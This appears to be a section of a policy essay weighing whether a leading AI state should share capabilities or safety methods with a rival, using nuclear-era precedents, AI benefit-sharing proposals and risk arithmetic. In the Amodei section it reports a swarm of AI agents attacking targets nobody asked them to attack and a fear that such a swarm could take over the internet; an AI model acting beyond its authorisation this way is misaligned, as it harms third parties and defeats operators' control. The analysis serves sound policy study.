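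Who the parties were limits the parallel more than their motives do. The superpowers bargained with weaker countries, and neither tried to persuade the other to leave the nuclear race in exchange for benefits. Many of the weaker countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Stafford and Trager concede that, when giving up a technology, such countries can take risks that a major power would not. The closest equivalent in AI would be a joint offer of help from the United States and China to all other countries. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a bargain with third countries than for one between the two leading rivals.

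### Did civil nuclear help spread the bomb?

If the help itself made weapons programmes more likely, the leader might be giving its rival the means to abandon the promised restraint. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and concluded that nuclear help had that effect. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann found further support in the histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and developed the argument in *Atomic Assistance* (2012).

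Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for help given through the IAEA. Countries that received the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that make and handle reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This bears closely on Stafford and Trager's proposal because they take the IAEA as a model.

Fuhrmann's results also give some support for attaching conditions to help. As Stafford and Trager note, he found that joining the treaty lowered the chance of starting a weapons programme. Help would then raise the risk and the promise of restraint would lower it, as expected in a successful bargain. But countries that did not want a bomb were presumably more willing to sign, so the treaty's own effect may be smaller than it appears.

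Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) answered Fuhrmann in the journal that had published his article. Miller (2017) later made the fullest challenge to the wider view that civil nuclear power spreads weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes, year by year from 1954 to 2000. The table gives his comparisons before any adjustment for other differences. Its last row covers 1954 to 2017.

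| Comparison | Without a power programme | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (power reactor operating) | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (power reactor operating or under construction) | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The link between nuclear power and weapons programmes in the second row may arise partly because richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both. After Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, a power programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of nuclear power was negative, though not clearly different from zero. He also counted 28 countries with power programmes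 that never sought weapons between 1945 and 2009.

The percentages in the table imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with a reactor operating or under construction. With so few cases, Miller's data can suggest that a large effect is unlikely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. In his unadjusted results, the link weakened noticeably when he dropped just Iran, whose power programme was dormant when it began seeking weapons.

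Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including those for training and research. Miller counted only power reactors that countries had begun to build. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. Both could be right if know-how makes a bomb easier to build while a large civil industry makes it harder to build one unnoticed.

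Miller gives a political explanation for his result. A country with a power programme buys from foreign firms, admits inspectors and has visible sites that intelligence agencies can watch, and it has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so suppliers could credibly threaten to cut a customer off. Suppliers also tightened their terms over time. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the main group of suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. Israel, North Korea and Iraq (after 1981) did much of their weapons work in secret, without a power programme to draw attention to it.

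This mechanism is almost the reverse of the one in Stafford and Trager's model. Miller's customers keep their promises because they depend on the supplier, whereas in the model the supplier keeps its promise because the customer could do without it. A bargain over AI would need some of both mechanisms, but strengthening one weakens the other. A laggard that depends on the leader's machines has a strong reason not to cheat but little protection if the leader does. Learning the leader's methods would give the laggard more protection but less reason to keep its own promise.

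The nuclear record may also offer little evidence about sharing with rivals. Fuhrmann's doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that states were more likely to trade in civil nuclear technology with allies and with countries that shared an enemy, and less likely to trade with countries they had fought. A leader that sold AI to its main rival would be making a kind of sale that nuclear suppliers mostly avoided.

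### Bargains proposed for AI

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes such a bargain for a coalition of states, probably led by the United States. According to the essay *Sharing the AI Windfall*, members would commit to regulating AI at home and stopping the spread of harmful capabilities, and the shared benefits would compensate them for the burden of regulation. The proposal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty in that many countries would join on common terms.

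*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from sharing power, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. The two can overlap, since a large and irrevocable gift of money can also shift power. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, benefits alone might not be enough. China would worry that the United States could later break the agreement, keep the new technology and leave China with little in return for stopping. China might even attack American data centres. An offer of real power would reduce that worry, but the United States would give up part of the advantage that a conditional bargain is meant to protect.

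The essay lists many things the United States could offer while staying ahead:

- It could supply narrow models for tasks such as health care, or models that help with defence more than attack, in place of general ones.
- It could supply general models one to three generations behind its best, over a connection that it monitors and can cut.
- It could slow the models down or limit how many copies run at once.
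- It could offer other states a part in testing its models, or a voice in decisions about them.

Most of these would give China less than Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the laggard learns how the leader's older discoveries work. A say in decisions could give China more, and the essay counts that as power-sharing if China has real influence over them.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) considers three things states could share: development resources, access to finished systems and a portion of AI's profits. It warns that all three options may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, or unworkable if the main parties' interests conflict. Sharing could also put dangerous capabilities in more hands or intensify competition between developers. Leading states may refuse to give up anything of strategic value, and a powerful state could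 use what it shares to coerce the recipient.

These dangers would differ among the three options if the recipient were a rival. Development resources would most help the rival build its own frontier systems, so they carry the greatest risk of intensifying the race. Access spreads capability more directly, but the leader can limit it unless the model's weights are open. Money is the least dangerous to share, although a rival could spend it on chips. The threat of coercion is greatest with anything the leader can withdraw, which is one reason a rival might prefer the options that worry the leader most.

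Much of this work is about poorer countries and potential partners. Dennis and colleagues treat the United States and China as the two main states with frontier AI and note that either might share benefits to limit the other's influence. Such a programme could win support for safety rules among third countries and still leave the two leaders racing. It could even give each a new reason to stay ahead, since the state with the better models has more to offer.

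*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a deal between the leaders themselves proceed in small steps that each side can reverse. China might halt part of its frontier work without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke its word. This would preserve the threat on which Stafford and Trager's bargain depends. But the threat fails if the leader comes so close to a decisive strategic advantage that restarting would be too late. A laggard that expected this would have to decide whether to accept the deal well before then.

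## The case for sharing safety methods and withholding capabilities

Sharing only safety methods, the third position, requires much less of both sides than a conditional bargain does. The leader needs nothing in return, because an AI system that escaped its operators in a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want the United States to prioritize AI safety, both in its own work and in cooperation with others, and they observe that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

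American mistakes can endanger China as well. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. Intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to assess the ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

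### Permissive action links

Advocates of safety sharing often point to the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, so a rogue officer or a thief cannot set it off. The United States developed these locks around 1960, when it kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. President Kennedy ordered the locks installed on those weapons in 1962.

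An unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy an American city, so Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In the early 1960s the United States therefore shared basic designs for its locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with the Soviet Union. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons, which let the United States share them while keeping its warhead designs secret.

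The United States later withheld PALs from China and Pakistan, although it was on better terms with both than it had been with the Soviet Union in 1962. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) attributes the difference to the technology's complexity. A country can share a simple safety method with a rival as an idea, and the rival's engineers can work out the details. A complex method depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that specialists learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Sharing it requires long, close contact between the two sides' experts. Governments are reluctant to allow this contact because the giver may reveal how its weapons work and the recipient may reveal weaknesses in its arsenal.

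By the 1990s PALs had become complex in this way. Engineers had built them deep into the warhead so that nobody could bypass the lock without disabling the weapon. As a result, explaining the lock meant explaining part of the warhead.

| Recipient | Method | Earlier contact between specialists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Early, simple locks | Some | Shared the basic designs |
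| Russia, 1990s | Complex methods for securing warheads and nuclear material | Extensive | Worked with Russian laboratories from 1994 to 2005 |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks | Limited | Withheld the locks, but held other laboratory exchanges until 1999 |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Modern locks | Little | Withheld the locks, but gave other help with security |

The Soviet case suggests that a country can transfer a simple method to a rival despite intense hostility. In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories worked together on much harder problems. Their scientists already knew each other, partly through the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured the other's nuclear tests. But Russia was then poor and no longer an open enemy, and the United States badly wanted to stop the theft of Russian nuclear material, so the complexity of the problems and the scientists'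 earlier contact do not fully explain the collaboration.

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer eager to learn, and that cooperation on nuclear science, power and safety followed soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. Contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories came much later and ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American officials had feared that China would learn too much about American weapons from modern permissive action links (PALs).

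Sharing PALs with Pakistan was harder still. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had a strong interest in keeping Pakistani weapons away from terrorists, but Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricts nuclear help to Pakistan, which it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. That restriction could explain part of the American refusal to share PALs, even if they had been simple.

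Four cases are too few to settle how much each cause matters, but they suggest that a leader should build contacts between specialists before it needs them. The current trend is in the other direction. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). The non-profit, which helped to host talks at the centre in July 2026, is trying to keep experts talking.

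### Which areas of AI safety rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research resemble the early PAL. They assessed four risks of cooperating with a rival. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or strengthen the rival relative to the leader. It might expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. Or it might give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use. They then rated four areas of research by judgement, without trying to measure the risks or weigh them against the benefits.

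| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Strengthens the rival relative to the leader | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

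Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It scores well because checking a known claim teaches the other side little. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining risks come from the checking process. An inspector in a data centre may notice the security systems, and a rival that helped design the checks may have built in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

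Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score best because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main worry is political, since states and companies have used international standards to favour their own products.

Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. A rival could use the same computers to build something dangerous, though the leader would be more likely to notice on a shared machine. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack. They carry a less obvious risk because testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and those techniques also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling early language models to "think step by step" made them much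 better at many tasks. Testing whether a model could help with biological or nuclear weapons also requires expert knowledge that no government wants to pass on.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, but they do not rule out the other two. Their ratings also reveal a weakness in the case for sharing safety methods. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that the rival does not already know, so sharing them may not prevent many accidents. Sharing a leader's best unpublished technique for controlling a powerful model might prevent more, but it is also more likely to reveal how the leader builds its models.

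Protecting model weights may be a useful exception. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for guarding weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret. A leader gains if thieves cannot steal its rival's models, and it can help develop such standards without teaching the rival how to train a better model.

The American research institute RAND favors stricter limits. Its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls it the safer choice to avoid technical cooperation and work on incident reporting and risk management protocols instead. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how to do it. RAND also uses the history of PALs to argue that early meetings between experts, even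 unambitious ones, could make closer cooperation possible in an emergency. This approach would postpone the joint technical work on verification that Bucknall and colleagues consider promising.

The two governments have begun with roughly what RAND recommended. On 26 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Huxiu adds that they had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.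 If each government sets its own threshold, it can avoid reporting its most embarrassing accidents.

### Safety research that makes systems more useful

An early PAL did not make a bomb more powerful, but in AI, safety is often hard to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce higher-rated ones. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and also far better at doing what its users ask. As RAND points out, the technique works equally well whether the raters reward liberal values or Communist Party ideology.

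Other safety methods can also improve capabilities, though less directly. A test of a model's hacking skill can be used to train models to hack. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models to check that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. According to RAND, these designs made models no safer but cheaper to build, which would particularly help Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips because of American export controls.

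The problem may extend beyond particular techniques, because reliability is itself a capability. More than a hundred experts from thirteen countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It maintains that sharing much safety research often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost," and compares this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging information on aviation safety. But it also calls worries about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and says progress on these problems is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard." If so, a leader that solves them for its rival also removes one of the main obstacles to the rival's wider use of AI, including in its armed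 forces. RAND also worries that better safety methods would encourage Chinese organisations to move faster on AI.

This objection is strongest against methods that the rival does not yet have. RLHF is public knowledge, so explaining it to Chinese engineers now would add almost nothing to their abilities. Much safety research is also public from the start. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country. The harm from sharing an unpublished method depends on how soon the rival would have found it anyway. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster.

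A leader therefore has to judge how much each method would reduce the rival's accidents and how much it would add to the rival's capabilities. Governments will often find this hard, because the people who understand an unpublished method best usually work for the company that developed it and have commercial reasons to call it too sensitive to share. A leader can avoid some of these judgements by sharing a method once its own models no longer use it, but by then the rival may have gone through its most dangerous period without it.

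### A rival that still fears being overpowered

Sharing safety methods does little to reassure a rival that fears the leader's growing power. In the earlier four-period example, attacking at once was worth 0.7 more to the laggard than the best available peace, because its chance of winning a later war was about to fall. Safety methods do not stop that fall, and they give the laggard no reason to stay at peace, because it keeps them whether or not it attacks. Help that the leader could cut off after an attack would give the laggard such a reason, but that help would have to make up the whole 0.7, more than a sixth of everything the two states are competing for.

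PALs had no visible effect on the arms race either. The Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in 1962 to about forty thousand in the mid-1980s. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed to in 2026 has the same limit. American negotiators kept chip export controls off the agenda, and Huxiu says the channel manages collisions and does not affect the race. A laggard that remains afraid also has a reason to skip any safety step that slows it down, even if the leader has given it the method.

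Safety talks could even make the laggard more nervous. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reports former American officials' view that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and might reasonably suspect, as Pakistani officials did about PALs, that the help comes with an attempt to find their weak points.

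Two kinds of safety sharing could still offer some reassurance. One is sharing verification tools, which do not narrow the gap themselves but could allow the two states to agree on limits that do. If China could check how much computing power went into American training runs, it would have less reason to assume the worst about a secret project. But the tools could not show what a future American government would do with its lead, which is the problem Patell and Guest found with most forms of reassurance.

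The other is help with cyber defence. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities, including in cybersecurity. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in software that Chinese banks and power stations use, and the United States tells China about it in time to fix it. China would then have less to fear from that model, even without access to it. But American intelligence agencies could no longer use the flaw for spying, and if much of the same software runs in military networks, the United States would give up some of the advantage this position is meant to preserve.

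## The case against sharing: more holders, weaker safeguards and no way back

Opponents of sharing can accept that a frightened rival is dangerous and still think a rival with the leader's best model is more dangerous. Any holder could cause a catastrophe through malice or a mistake, and the harm would not stop at its borders. Opponents would therefore keep the number of holders as low as possible and, above all, exclude governments they expect to be careless or hostile.

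### The arithmetic of several holders

Suppose each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Holders and their yearly risk | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
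| Two at 1% each | 2% | 18% |
| One at 1%, one at 3% | 4% | 33% |
| Ten at 1% each | 9.6% | 63% |

Sharing with a single rival adds only one holder, so the added risk depends mostly on how careful that rival is. A rival three times as careless as the leader would roughly quadruple the yearly risk.

The formula overstates the danger if failures are correlated. Two states running copies of the same model might both fail because of the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, where the leader has a 1% risk, the rival has a 3% risk, and the leader fails only when the rival does too, the total risk is 3%, not 4%.

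The argument also holds only if *p* is fairly large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. If every holder of frontier AI kept its yearly risk that low, the combined risk from ten of them would be about 0.003% a year, and their number would hardly matter. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would instead tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control because they would think falling behind was worse.

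### The unilateralist's curse

Sharing also increases the number of governments that can separately decide to take a dangerous step, such as letting an AI system redesign itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such steps become too likely even if everyone means well. In the paper's model, several agents each estimate an action's value to the world. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. One agent is enough to make the action happen, so the outcome depends only on the most optimistic estimate.

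Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the action is −1, so nobody should take it. A single agent would wrongly act about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of them acts rises to 29% with two agents and about 50% with four. If the action is clearly worse, with a true value of −2, the chance is only about 2% with one agent and 5% with two. The curse is therefore strongest for steps whose danger is hard to judge, as it often is with frontier AI.

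According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The curse applies equally to actions that any one agent can spoil. A sole holder can pause whenever it wants, but if there are two, either can end a joint pause by carrying on.

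Unlike the agents in this model, rival governments do not all want what is best for the world. One might take a step it knows is bad for everyone else because it expects to benefit, which makes the problem worse. But two governments can identify and talk to each other, and each could demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an agent who shares the decision with one other should act only if its estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and with three others only if it is above 1. This works only if every agent follows the same rule, and rivals may not trust each other to do so.

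*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. Many people who acted alone against general opinion turned out to be right. But nobody would be left to record a mistake that ended humanity, so history is a poor guide to the worst cases.

### Theft and irreversibility

A second copy of a model gives thieves a second target. If thieves had a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the leader and a 10% chance from the rival, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise from 5% to 14.5%. The leader can improve its own security but has little influence over the rival's. Even American companies may be easy to penetrate. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most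 companies' AI projects.

A thief could be a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a similar group with AI guidance could make a pathogen that spreads by itself. Defenders would struggle to keep up, because cures take a long time to develop, and power and water systems can run on outdated software for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues support spreading a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

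The leader also cannot take back a model's weights once it has shared them. If it withholds the model this year, it can still share it next year, so a leader that is unsure how careful its rival is has a reason to wait and find out. This reasoning assumes that waiting is safe, but the rival might attack in the meantime, and the leader could not undo that either.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

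The best-known recent defence of withholding comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

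Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's view that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, Amodei argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided losing control of their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with drones.

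On this view, a lead gives a careful developer time to work on safety. American companies that are eight months ahead can spend up to eight months on extra testing without falling behind. If they gave China their best model, almost any extra testing would put them behind.

Amodei therefore wants the United States to protect its lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked the country not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also called for better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. His own company, Anthropic, already keeps its models from China and, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee, from companies anywhere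 in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

Amodei (2026) does not reject all cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* restates his aim as coordinating with China on AI safety while keeping export controls, which means sharing on safety but not capabilities. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared. They endorsed slowing down in general, not his China policy specifically.

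Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers neglect the risk of losing control, and says that American companies are not preventing it carefully themselves. The incident that alarmed Amodei supports the second point, since the agents belonged to an American company. Chinese critics see self-interest in Amodei's argument. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI." The ministry's reaction also suggests that withholding AI can increase the fear that makes a lagging rival dangerous.

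In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) develops that worry. He agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a closing window, the situation in which Powell expects a declining state to attack. He also questions which lead matters, since a country can have the best model and still lag in robots, factories or energy. A few months' advantage on a frontier model may therefore not bring military dominance. If he is right, the leader would give up less by sharing, but the laggard would also have less need for the reassurance.

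A large part of the American lead might survive a transfer. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a few months of research. With the same model, the United States could run far more copies, including copies that do AI research. If so, giving away the weights would set the leader back by less time than Amodei's reasoning implies. It would also reassure China less, because China could still do far less with them than the United States could.

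### Arming an adversary

A rival could also deliberately use a shared model to control its own people or to fight. Shultz criticizes Amodei but accepts that the Chinese authorities use AI to restrict speech and to help the police predict crime. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. For a reader concerned mainly with catastrophe, the chance of permanent repression matters more than a modest improvement in China's existing surveillance.

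In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, economists Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) asked when a technologically leading country loses by giving an adversary technology that improves both civilian production and arms. In their model, each of two countries divides its productive capacity between arms and consumer goods. With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes the goods it produced. Otherwise they fight over all the goods, and each wins a share equal to its share of the two countries' total arms.

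A transfer can raise or lower the leader's payoff. A more productive laggard can make more butter, which leaves more to win, but it can also make more guns, and the leader responds by arming more heavily. If the laggard's capacity is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) times the leader's, the laggard makes only guns, and any small improvement in its technology harms the leader. Above that threshold, further improvements benefit the leader.

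In the table, the leader has a capacity of 12 and conflict is certain (σ = 0), so the model's threshold is 4.

| Laggard's capacity | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A transfer of all the leader's technology lowers the leader's payoff from 6.8 to 6 if the laggard starts at 1, but raises it from 5.4 to 6 if the laggard starts at 2. If the laggard that starts at 2 can absorb only enough to reach 6, the leader's payoff falls to 4.5. The leader therefore has most reason to refuse when the gap is wide, conflict is likely and the laggard is slow to absorb technology. With an even chance of peace, the threshold would fall to about 1.7, and the leader would gain from any transfer to a laggard that started at 2.

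These results support the case against sharing less than its proponents might expect. Capacity in the model means a country's whole economy, and China's is well over a third the size of America's, so it is above the threshold even if conflict is certain. Taken literally, the model implies that the United States would gain from making China more productive. It also implies that both countries would arm more heavily, which should worry anyone whose main concern is a catastrophic war. The model cannot show whether sharing would make such a war less likely, because it fixes the chance of conflict in advance. It also leaves out accidents and misuse.

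Camacho and colleagues compared the model with patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Technology flowed less often from leaders to laggards where there was conflict, where the gap was wide and where the laggard was less able to absorb it. The pattern fits the theory but does not show that withholding technology made anyone safer.

### Sabotage as an alternative to sharing

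Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to restrain rivals without giving them anything, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rival would disable the project before it succeeded. The rival could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles.

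The leader could not easily protect itself. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Since each state knows that the other can sabotage its data centres, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this stalemate would probably delay superintelligence and prevent many cases in which people lose control of AI.

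Under this strategy, the laggard gains security from being able to stop the leader's most threatening project. It then has less need for a copy of the leader's model, so the number of holders need not grow. To keep the threat from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services.

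They aim their measures against the spread of AI mainly at terrorists and small pariah states, which threats are less likely to restrain, and treat China as a power to deter. But they also reject selling chips to any buyer, adversaries included, as not a credible policy, and they want inspectors to catch chips smuggled into China.

Deterrence of this kind depends on each side knowing how far the other has progressed, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence would be good enough. If deterrence fails, the result is the limited attack that advocates of sharing hope to prevent. Deterrence might also fail to limit the number of holders. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing model weights among the covert steps a state might take, and a state that stole the leader's weights could run the model itself.

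### Opponents of the race itself

Some people oppose spreading frontier AI because they think nobody should be building the next generation of it yet. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on its behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Amodei's plan to use the lead to proceed cautiously would not be enough, and the two countries would probably need an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

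Sharing capabilities would work against a US slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown at home would also slow China, partly because American models would be less capable. Giving China a stronger model could instead speed up its research just when the two governments were trying to agree on a limit. The same objection to sharing follows from Katzke and Futerman's proposal for a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. Both proposals would offer China American restraint, which could calm its fears without creating another holder of frontier AI, if China could verify it.

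### The reply that the rival will get there anyway

Advocates of sharing can answer that withholding only delays the rival. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's warning that Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If China will soon have an equally capable model anyway, sharing mainly gives it one earlier rather than adding a new holder.

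The added risk then depends on how long the rival would need to reach the same capability without help. Suppose a rival with the model would run a 3% risk of catastrophe each year, and its weaker models carry no such risk. Sharing adds about 1.5% in total if the rival would otherwise catch up in six months, and nearly 9% if it would need three years.

Opponents answer that the rival is catching up partly because the leader's technology leaks, and that the leader can reduce those leaks. Anthropic urges the United States and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up." Opponents also argue that even a few months' delay could be valuable if developers used that time to learn to control a new kind of system. A rival that received a model good at AI research could use it to develop the next model sooner as well.

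A short lead weakens both the case for sharing and the case against it. Sharing would add little risk and leave the leader almost as much time for caution, but a rival so close behind would also have less reason to fear being overpowered.

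## Does narrowing the gap between rivals make a race safer?

Advocates of sharing expect a trailing state to stop rushing if it can keep up with the leader. Opponents reply that two states have the strongest reason to neglect safety when they are nearly tied, while a clear leader has time to be careful. Mathematical models of such races support each side under some conditions.

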